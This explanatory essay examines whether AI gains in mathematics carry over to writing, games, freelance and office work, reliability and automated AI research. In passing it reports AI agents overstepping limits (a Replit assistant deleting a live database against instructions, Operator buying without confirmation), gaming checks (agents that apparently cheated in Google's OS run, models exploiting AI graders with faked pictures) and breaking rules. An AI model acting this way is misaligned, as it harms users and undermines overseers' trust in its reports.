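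Writing is the clearest exception. Every, a media and software company with about 30 staff, tested Astra on its own work and called it a real step back for writing. Nobody there who tried it switched back to it. The company also complained that Astra couldn't vary its designs and stopped too early when building software from start to finish. These are one small team's impressions, and some users disagree. One found Astra much clearer than the leading Claude models, though worse in judgment.

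METR has tried to test judgment more systematically. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet within a year, the best designs had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". This is progress in the kind of work where skeptics expect the least, since proof checkers can't grade an evaluation design.

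### Unfamiliar games

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test how well a system learns something new, so practice in mathematics should not help with them. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. When it came out in March 2026, people with no preparation could solve all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1 percent, as The Decoder reported in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

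The scoring is harsh. For each level a model gets

*(human moves ÷ AI moves)²*

up to a maximum of 1, where the human is the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that takes 100 moves where the person took 10 gets 1 percent. Thinking between moves costs nothing.

| ARC-AGI-3 score in 2026, in percent | Standard setup | OpenAI's setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March) | 0.26 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2 | – |
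| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8 | 38.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3 | 100 |

The setup, often called a *harness*, is the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can remember. In July, the standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, while OpenAI's setup kept the reasoning and summarized older material, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By September, the standard setup let a model carry forward notes it selected, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Part of the rise in that column may therefore come from better memory.

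Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, discounts the higher figure because of the gap between 62.7 and 99.9 percent. That seems too severe, since a person playing a new game also remembers what happened a few moves ago, and Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use if nobody designed them for the test. Even 70.3 percent is high, about what a model would score if it finished every level with 19 percent more moves than the human player.

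Within nine months, models went from failing at unfamiliar games to learning them about as efficiently as a good first-time player, which is probably the best single piece of evidence against Chollet's own argument. This isn't proof, because the developers may have trained the models on similar games. Small teams have also done well with systems built for the purpose. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a team called Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 percent in the December 4 results, but nobody would expect its system to prove theorems or run a hospital ward. Learning a game with clear feedback in an afternoon is also much simpler than learning how a particular office works over six months.

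### An early sign or a special case

Astra's reception shows how far apart these abilities can be in one model. Mowshowitz says it has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom": it solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. It is also good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user needed. Most reactions in the review were negative, but mathematicians and people with hard technical problems were often delighted. One had spent two months on a mathematics project with Claude Opus 5.5 before Astra finished it.

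One reading is that mathematics is ahead and other fields will follow. METR's 2025 comparison supports this, because computer use was about two years behind but improving at a similar rate. At the time, METR couldn't say whether such fields would catch up or stagnate. Computer use has since improved. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scores 82 percent on one test of browsing, and even people who dislike Astra give it jobs that involve operating a computer. The ARC scores and the better evaluation designs also support this reading.

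On the other reading, mathematics is a special case because a computer can mark every attempt. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks is a version of this view. The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits it. The proof was about 230 times as long as it needed to be, which no human author would have tolerated, but a proof checker tests only whether a proof is correct. Claude did shorten it later, but that doesn't count against this view, because a proof's length is as easy to check as its correctness.

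AI does lag in some kinds of work, but the evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. Naam's figures for highly reliable work at OpenAI suggest that it is. AI has improved on METR's judgment tasks, which test the kind of work where it lags, though Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Without a trend, nobody can say whether AI's ability in management is two years behind its ability in mathematics, as it is in computer use, or much further behind.

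The scores are better explained by training methods carrying over between fields than by skills carrying over. Models improved quickly in fields where developers could create practice tasks and grade them automatically, which now include browsing and probably games. If mathematical skill spread by itself, a model that can help with research mathematics should at least have become a better writer than its predecessor. OpenAI may not have tried very hard to improve the writing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, says coming releases will prioritize making the models nicer to work with. If writing and judgment then improve as fast as mathematics did, the view that mathematics is a special case will be much less convincing.

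## How AI does on whole jobs rather than test questions

GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, found that the model completed only 21 percent of a set of real freelance projects well enough for a client to accept. This gap is further evidence that skills do not transfer easily.

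### From the exam to the office

An exam question about a lease includes every clause needed to answer it. A lawyer working on a real lease dispute may have to find out that the tenant signed an amendment two years ago, that the only copy is in a former colleague's email, and that the landlord would settle if someone telephoned. The work takes weeks instead of minutes, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Mistakes can also do more harm than losing a mark on an exam, since a missed filing deadline can lose the case.

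*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples of serious mistakes that AI agents have already made. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice.

### Paid freelance projects

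The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on work that clients have already paid people to do. The team built it with freelancers on the platform Upwork. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers supplied past projects, and the team kept 240 of the projects. These took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours. The median price was $200 and the average was $633.

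Each agent gets the client's brief and files. In one project, it must redesign an engagement ring around a different cut of stone and produce a 3D model and realistic pictures. In another, it must animate a one-minute advertisement for a tree-care company, starting with only the voice-over. Three evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*.

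In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, automated 2.5 percent of projects, or six of 240. Nearly half of the failures were amateurish, and more than a third were incomplete, such as a video that stopped early. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent. That October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 21.25 percent, or 51 projects, one more than GPT-6 Astra.

Better test conditions account for some of that rise. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that agents in July had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent also critiqued each piece of work so that the first agent could revise it. But the models improved too. Under the July conditions, GPT-5.5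 scored only 6.3 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 8.3 percent, although Fable 5 had a larger budget than either.

One of GPT-5.5's failures shows why people evaluate the work. A client had asked for a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude, misshapen 3D model that looked nothing like the picture. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that was supposed to open the files and catch failures like this. Its results matched the human evaluators' on older AI models, but it passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did.

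The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so developers might still get some use from it in training. But as in the rubric experiments, a model could learn to exploit the grader, in this case by faking pictures.

### Office documents and specialist software

AI does far better on written office work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including compliance officers, film editors and estate agents, in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote from a price list. Other professionals compare the AI's document with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie.

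In October 2025 the best models were approaching the experts' quality on GDPval. The best score, counting wins and ties against the experts, reached 74 percent by February 2026, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 percent in April. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra in September did not include GDPval, perhaps because there was little room left to improve.

GDPval's scores probably overstate the models' abilities. Brand and Burnham point out that each task either includes all the information the model needs or requires the model to find it on the web. About 5 percent of the tasks require predictions about a period that has since passed, so a model can look up what happened. A grader comparing two reports can also prefer the clearer one without noticing that a figure in it is wrong.

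*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is much stricter. It contains nearly 1,500 tasks drawn from projects that specialists had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. The tasks cover 55 fields, from insurance to brain imaging, and agents often have to use the profession's own software. Scripts do most of the grading, and on many tasks the work earns no credit unless it meets a required condition. For example, an agent's instructions for a cutting machine score zero if they would make the tool collide with something, however precise they are otherwise.

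In June 2026 the best agent fully completed 24 percent of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam, and almost none of the hardest ones. Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the original version, *Agents' Last Exam*, now lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 38.2 percent. Its leaderboard for a revised set of 122 tasks, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 45.9 percent. OpenAI announced a score of 59.3 percent for GPT-6 Astra, but that includes partial credit. Astra fully completed 34.2 percent of the original tasks.

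| Percent of tasks passed | Time a person needs | GPT-5.5 | Best later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | about 7 hours | 84.9 | – |
| *Agents' Last Exam*, original tasks | hours to weeks | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| *Remote Labor Index* | 29 hours on average | 6.3 | 21.3 |

The same model can look like an expert, a weak trainee or a near-total failure, depending on the trial. Project length explains little of this variation. In the *Remote Labor Index*, success did not fall as projects got longer, contrary to the assumption behind time horizons. The kind of work matters more. GDPval tasks mostly require text and office files, which are abundant in models' training data, while most of the freelance projects in the *Remote Labor Index* require images, audio or 3D models.

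Sun and colleagues also found that about three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, rather than from carrying out a good plan badly. Agents that didn't know how specialists would do the job often improvised a script instead of opening the specialists' software. This fits Ramani and Wang's argument that professions depend on knowledge nobody has written down.

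Even so, the low scores may not last. Sun and colleagues think progress speeds up once a field has a widely used test that a computer can mark. If they are right, their own test could help developers extend the training methods that worked in mathematics to dozens of other fields. It would help less with open-ended work, because the team rejected tasks with no checkable result. For example, they would accept a task to copy an existing game exactly, but not one to "design a game with monsters".

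Other trials also suggest that progress is fast but uneven. *ShellBench* (2026) describes AutomationBench, a set of 600 business tasks in simulated software, with company rules to follow and misleading records. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1 percent on it, and GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4 percent. But the best agent on Snorkel AI's site passes only 15.8 percent of tasks on a test of building financial models in spreadsheets.

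Low scores on new tests should be discounted somewhat, because test builders look for tasks that current models fail. *APEX-Agents* (2026) sets 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, and Brand and Burnham note that reviewers used language models to make the tasks harder. The best score in February was 30 percent, and it is hard to know what the same model would have scored on an ordinary week's work at a bank.

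In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used a much broader sample. Experienced workers judged AI's output more than 60,000 times, on over 6,000 tasks drawn from a US government list of what each occupation does. The results showed broad, continuous improvement and little sign of sudden jumps in a few kinds of work. This is good evidence against the view that progress has been confined to mathematics and code. But the researchers chose only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so the study provides no evidence about work such as boiler repair or bedside care.

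### Reliability

An employer also needs to know whether an agent that did a job correctly today will do it correctly again tomorrow. *READY or Not* (2026) notes that trials of professional work mostly measure whether an agent completes the work and how well, not whether it is reliable in daily operation.

Small error rates become serious over long jobs. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and one uncorrected mistake anywhere ruins the job, its chance of completing *n* independent steps is

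*pⁿ*

If an AI has a 99 percent chance of getting each step right, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per step, the chance is about 90 percent for 100 steps and about 37 percent for 1,000.

Errors compound more slowly when an agent notices and repairs its mistakes, because only the ones it misses count. If an agent errs on 1 percent of steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten errors, its effective error rate is 0.1 percent, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. A coding agent, for example, can run the tests, see a failure and try again. The Center for AI Safety found that adding a critic improved the freelance work because agents overrated their own output and didn't check it properly. Catching a mistake afterward doesn't help much if it is hard to undo, such as a payment sent to the wrong person.

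Mistakes also aren't independent. On CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.6 averages 67 percent on a single attempt at each task and 58 percent when all three attempts must succeed. If every attempt at every task had an independent 67 percent chance of success, the second figure would be 30 percent. Like GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the model evidently succeeds nearly every time on some tasks and fails nearly every time on others. This pattern is much easier to work with than random failure, provided somebody can tell in advance which tasks the model will fail.

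Rabanser and colleagues measure this directly. They run each task five times, find the share of successful runs *p̂*, and define the consistency of outcomes as

*average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²*

An agent's consistency score on a task is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and close to 0 if it succeeds about half the time. Imagine two agents that each succeed in 80 percent of runs. The first always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so its consistency is 1. The second succeeds 80 percent of the time on every task, so its consistency is 0.36. A manager could give the first agent the tasks it is good at and keep the rest for people, but would have to check everything the second agent did.

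The team combined consistency with *robustness* (whether the agent copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions) and *predictability* (whether its stated confidence matches its results). They separately scored *safety* (how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm results), so that rare disasters wouldn't be lost in a good average. They tested 15 models released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on general research tasks and simulated customer service.

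Overall reliability improved only slightly, even though the models became much more accurate. It rose moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the more open-ended research tasks. Models handled broken tools well, but some still did worse when a customer wrote "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The newer models predicted their overall accuracy better. On the research tasks, however, they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, which is what a supervisor would most want to know. Safety improved more clearly, with the newest models breaking far fewer rules. The most common violation was incorrect charges and refunds.

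The overall measure is somewhat harsh, because two-thirds of the consistency score depends on whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time, which a customer who received the right refund wouldn't notice. But the consistency of the outcomes was also low. A more serious limit is that the study used only two sets of tasks, one with just 26 tasks, and tested none of the models released this autumn.

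Reliability matters more when no person checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. Programmers adopted coding assistants early, despite the errors, because they could review each change before using it. This is a good reason to expect AI to spread first as a helper, with the same limit on speed that skeptics see in chatbots.

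### The $916 operating system

Company demonstrations often suggest that agents are much closer to working alone. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built a working operating system from a single prompt. MCP Directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026) reports that, by Google's figures, 93 agents made 15,314 calls to the Gemini 3.5 Flash model over 12 hours for $916.92.

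In the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed the announcement and found that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines. Google had not said how many attempts it took to write the prompt. The company said nobody guided or corrected the agents during the final run, but it did not define what counted as human help or say whether anyone had restarted or approved anything. In an earlier run the agents had apparently cheated, so the team added safeguards and started again. The $916.92 covers computing but not the work of the people who wrote the prompt and added the safeguards.

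The agents may also have had many examples to copy. Students often build simple operating systems as coursework, and many of these systems are online. Google raised this possibility but didn't report checking for copied code, and it didn't release the prompt, the code or the logs. Google also described a second project, in which agents built a small version of the game-playing program AlphaZero, and denied that this was "simple regurgitation". AlphaZero is also well documented, so the same doubt applies.

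The reviewers still counted the run as evidence that agents can work for a very long time on some tasks without getting stuck. One reader replied that Google had published too little to support even that. The reader is right about this run alone, but METR's measurements of long software tasks make the claim believable. Even a fully documented success would reveal little about other fields, because agents get the most practice on software. Whoever wrote the thousands of lines of instructions had also already decided much of what to build.

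### What work trials leave out

Real clients change their minds, but in GDPval, *APEX-Agents* and the *Remote Labor Index*, the agent receives one set of instructions, works alone and hands in the result. Brand and Burnham point out that it can't ask what the client meant or show a draft, and has no information about a company's policies or strategy. The *Remote Labor Index* also leaves out projects that involve direct contact with clients, physical work or results that take months to judge. More generally, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) finds that agent tests concentrate on different kinds of work from those that employ most people and produce most economic value.

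Some researchers have tried to account for working with other people. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) placed agents in a simulated software firm where language models played the colleagues. Scale Labs now tests whether agents notice missing information and ask for it. Meta's Muse Wonder scores 80 percent and GPT-6 Astra 65 percent. But simulated colleagues are still more patient than real ones, and an agent working with them doesn't have to understand office politics.

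These omissions mostly make the trials easier than a job, but other features of the trials make AI look worse than it would in practice. Brand and Burnham note that Photoshop and some design programs would not run on the test computers, so agents had to use weaker substitutes. The pass rates also give no credit for a near miss. Gemini 4 Carbon fully completed 46 percent of the revised *Agents' Last Exam* tasks but earned 77 percent of the available credit. Fable 5's engagement ring failed partly because the prongs holding the stone looked unprofessional, which a jeweler might be able to fix quickly.

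All these trials also test AI on jobs as people do them now. Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI scored almost perfectly, people would spend more time planning, delegating and checking, rather than whole professions disappearing. For example, the tree-care company might have AI make 20 cheap advertisements instead of commissioning one polished one, then keep whichever brought in the most calls. All 20 would fail the *Remote Labor Index* if none matched the freelancer's.

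## Whether automating AI research would carry every other field along

An AI that fails most freelance projects might still be good enough at AI research to help build a successor that can complete them. This is the strongest reply to the skeptics, because it requires AI to master only one field. Automated researchers could then work on the abilities that models still lacked.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, set out the case and the obstacles to it. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. For automated AI research to carry every other field along, four things have to be true:

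1. AI already does a large part of the work of AI research. Few people contest this.
2. Within a few years AI will do nearly all of that work, including deciding which problems to study. This is contested.
3. The extra research will speed up progress, even though ideas get harder to find and computing power is limited. This is contested.
4. The resulting models will be skilled in other fields, including those where developers have little data and can't check results quickly. This is the most contested premise, and it has the least evidence behind it.

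Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent. AI research is unusually easy to automate because nearly all of it happens on computers, much of it can be clearly scored, and developers have detailed records of how their own staff do it.

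AI has also begun to speed up its own development in small ways. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's agent AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1 percent. That saving is tiny, but a self-improvement loop would consist of many such savings, each making the next one easier to find.

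### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff worked with the company's internal data from August 12 to October 29. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 key employees.

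Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old rate, the past year's progress would have taken about two years. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because it includes newer, unreleased models.

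METR estimates from all its evidence that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. If the pace has doubled, that implies it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI. METR thinks causes other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

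Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. One told METR that people find promising directions because they can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks", 80,000 Hours reports. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and a company doesn't move 12 times faster just because each employee does.

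A July analysis by METR shows how a large speedup in one task can produce a much smaller gain in overall productivity. Anthropic's researchers were producing eight times as much code as before. If code is of little use without other work, such as planning and interpreting experiments, researchers would put the time they save on coding into that other work. Coding would then have to be at least 23 times faster to explain the eightfold increase in code, but overall productivity would have risen only 2.75-fold.

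The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the test scores show a smaller speed-up. One of the models, Claude Mythos, came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for that, Ord finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic did not allow it to publish. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on the result using public data but ended up convinced by it. But Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with rivals' models instead of its own earlier ones, so part of it may have been catching up.

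Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the decision in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but although the public has good evidence that scores rose faster, it mostly has to take METR's word that AI was the main reason.

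The finding also applies only to well-specified tasks, such as a coding problem with a right answer. METR says the index may have overestimated the acceleration partly because it focuses on checkable tasks, and METR is even less certain about broader work. The index can also miss real progress. METR notes that improvement in AI's mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI is now solving Millennium Prize Problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades, according to 80,000 Hours.

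METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. A company could have plenty of data for raising its index but very little data about running a hospital ward.

### Ideas and computing power

Progress would keep accelerating only if automated researchers multiplied faster than ideas got harder to find. Chan and colleagues express this with *r*, roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research. If *r* is 1.2, doubling the effort eventually makes the software 2^1.2, or about 2.3, times as efficient. The same chips can then run 2.3 times as many AI researchers, so progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.7, the chips can run only 1.6 times as many, and progress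 gradually fades.

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r*, which Chan and colleagues cite, range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and no other obstacle arose, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. But the historical data behind these estimates are limited, and the condition that no other obstacle arises is hard to meet.

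Computing power is the most obvious thing that could. A million AI researchers might propose a million changes to a training method, but somebody has to test them on a limited number of chips. Whitfill and Wu write the problem as

*speed of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *θ* is a constant. *F* is research effort, which combines researchers with computing power for experiments. The exponent *φ* reflects how much harder ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and *λ* allows for researchers duplicating one another's work.

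The outcome depends on σ, the same elasticity of substitution as in the weak-link model, here measured between researchers and computing power. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce chips, for example by designing smaller and better experiments, and runaway progress is possible if *φ* + *λ* is more than 1. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips caps *F* however many AI researchers there are, and runaway progress would require *φ* alone to exceed 1. But if *φ* were that high, a fixed team of human researchers could also set off runaway progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

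Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite answers depending on what they counted. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries, and companies shifted their spending toward it. This suggests that computing power and researchers substitute well for each other, with σ at about 2.6. But leading models also grew, so each experiment near full scale became more expensive, even relative to salaries. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, they got a σ of −0.1. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

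The data are too poor to choose between these answers. Whitfill and Wu had one press report on how OpenAI divided its computing power in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong as a result. It would help a great deal if companies reported how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, as Chan and colleagues want them to.

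In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett borrow an estimate of σ from another industry, 0.7 for labor and capital in US manufacturing. At that value, they argue, an explosion driven by software alone would end before software became ten times as efficient. The weak-link formula shows why. If computing power makes up half the cost of research, unlimited free researchers could raise research effort only about fivefold, and if it makes up three-quarters, they could only about double it.

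Even a twofold gain would be large, and METR found a gain of about that size. One would expect the doubling at Anthropic at the start of a runaway process, but also from a one-time gain close to its ceiling. The pace of progress over the next year should help distinguish the two, because under a ceiling it would level off unless the company got many more chips.

### Choosing experiments well

An AI that picked better experiments would ease the shortage of chips, since it would learn more from each experiment. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this ability on eight open-ended AI research tasks, including selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested designs each experiment and interprets the result, while a fixed coding agent does the programming. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single high-end chip.

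Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same tasks with the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. If the best human attempt needs 20 hours of computing to reach a certain score and the model needs 10, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

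The quality of models' final results has improved much more slowly than the speed at which they reach a good result. Quality has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. One leading model also rarely repeated an experiment to see whether an improvement was just luck, while the strongest experts checked for this from the start.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having a model classify 540 of the AI solutions. None contained a component that was missing from the published literature, and most of the better ones combined known methods. The human solutions contained no new components either, so this isn't evidence that people are more original. But the test can't show whether AI would find the new learning method that many skeptics think it needs.

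The tasks also come with a score that measures progress, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had been able to see the score. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance. An older model's efficiency fell by a similar proportion, so there is no sign that ability without a score is improving more slowly than ability with one. This slightly favors the optimists, though it rests on two models.

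### Deciding what to study

*TasteVal* gives each model a problem to work on, but a head of research has to choose problems, usually long before anyone can tell whether the choice was good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer to testing this by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Across 92 pairs, they estimate that experienced researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from random guessing.

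The experts may share some mistaken preferences, so agreeing with them doesn't guarantee being right. But the result matches Anthropic's own account in *When AI builds itself*, which describes Claude as at least as good as skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, with large gaps remaining in its judgment about goals.

The gap between checkable and open-ended work therefore exists within AI research too. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its developers doubted that improving at one hard-to-check kind of research judgment carries over to others, and thought models would be much stronger by now if it did. If learning to tune training runs doesn't easily make a model better at choosing an AI research program, there is even less reason to expect it to make the model better at choosing a legal strategy.

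More copies of a model can't make up for judgment it lacks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology: it makes AI workers cheaper, so a company can run more of them, and it reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. The paper models these tasks as weak links, so waiting for people to choose research problems could delay the AI workers, however many there are. Those people would be far more productive than before, as people at Anthropic are, but their speed would limit the research.

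### Erdil's case for broad automation

Erdil and Barnett also expect most of AI's economic value to come from outside research. They estimate that formal research and development, public and private, has accounted for only about 20 percent of growth in US labor productivity since 1988. Much of the rest came from investment in equipment, better management and learning by doing. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor, so an AI that could do ordinary jobs would be worth more in those jobs than in a laboratory.

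They add that research jobs need a wide range of skills. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and for only one of the five most important. The other four included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They argue that by the time AI could do the whole job, it could also do most other jobs, so a large part of ordinary work would be automated before research was.

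For AI research, events have mostly contradicted Erdil and Barnett's argument. Developers have handed over much of their own coding and experimentation to AI, while the best agents still fail nearly four-fifths of the freelance projects in the *Remote Labor Index*. Writing when GPT-4.5 was a current model, Erdil and Barnett also noted that decades of better programming tools had never made research accelerate dramatically. METR's finding is the first strong evidence against extending that observation to AI. Their argument holds up much better for medicine and the other laboratory sciences, where faster programming doesn't speed up the preparation of samples.

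Their claim about value is compatible with recursive self-improvement. Automated researchers could produce the models, and most of the revenue from those models could come from accounting and customer service. The disagreement is over whether self-improvement inside AI companies could produce these ordinary skills, or whether companies would have to acquire them job by job.

### What a laboratory cannot produce

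Faster AI research doesn't automatically bring more data about the world. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats data as a separate ingredient of AI's abilities, so a shortage of data can limit what better algorithms achieve. Chan and colleagues say the shortage varies widely by field. An agent working on AI can make a change, test it and see at once whether it helped. In biology, feedback may be slow, noisy or expensive.

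Suppose a developer wants a model to write better treatment plans. Each round of improvement takes a month of work on the model, followed by six months to see how patients do. If AI makes that work ten times faster, a round takes 6.1 months instead of seven, so progress is only about 15 percent faster. If the work took six months and the wait took one, the same tenfold speedup would make progress more than four times as fast. Much of medicine, management and politics resembles the first case, while coding resembles the second.

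Optimists can reply that a better learner would need far less data, and that a company can develop one using only quick tests. The company could measure how fast a model picks up unfamiliar games, as ARC-AGI-3 does, improve the learning method, and then use it in hospitals. The big rise in ARC scores this year makes this believable. Hospitals also have decades of records with known outcomes, so a good learner could start with those instead of waiting for new results.

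This reply answers part of the objection. Learning from ten patients instead of ten thousand would save a great deal of money, but it would take just as long to see whether those ten recovered. Old records don't include treatments that nobody has tried, and they leave out much of what a good nurse notices. Where good records exist, an efficient learner could probably match ordinary practice quickly, but surpassing it, or learning work that nobody records, would still take time in the field.

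### Two kinds of acceleration

Automating AI research could have two different results. Models might improve ever faster at what companies can measure, such as code, proofs and short experiments, while progress in other fields was limited by how quickly each could gather data. Or the research might produce a general ability to learn, which would bring new skills even where feedback is slow. The findings at Anthropic and in *TasteVal* are good evidence for faster progress on measurable tasks, but almost no evidence either way about a general ability to learn. Chan and colleagues concede that AI could become superhuman in narrow areas such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it becomes superhuman in general.

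The most useful evidence would be how much practice each new model needs to learn an unfamiliar job. A developer could choose work its models had never trained on, such as settling insurance claims, and count how many graded examples each generation needed to match an experienced employee. If the number fell from tens of thousands to a few dozen, AI research would be producing an ability to learn new work that other fields could use. If it hardly fell while coding scores kept accelerating, the skeptics would be right that faster AI research does not carry other fields along.

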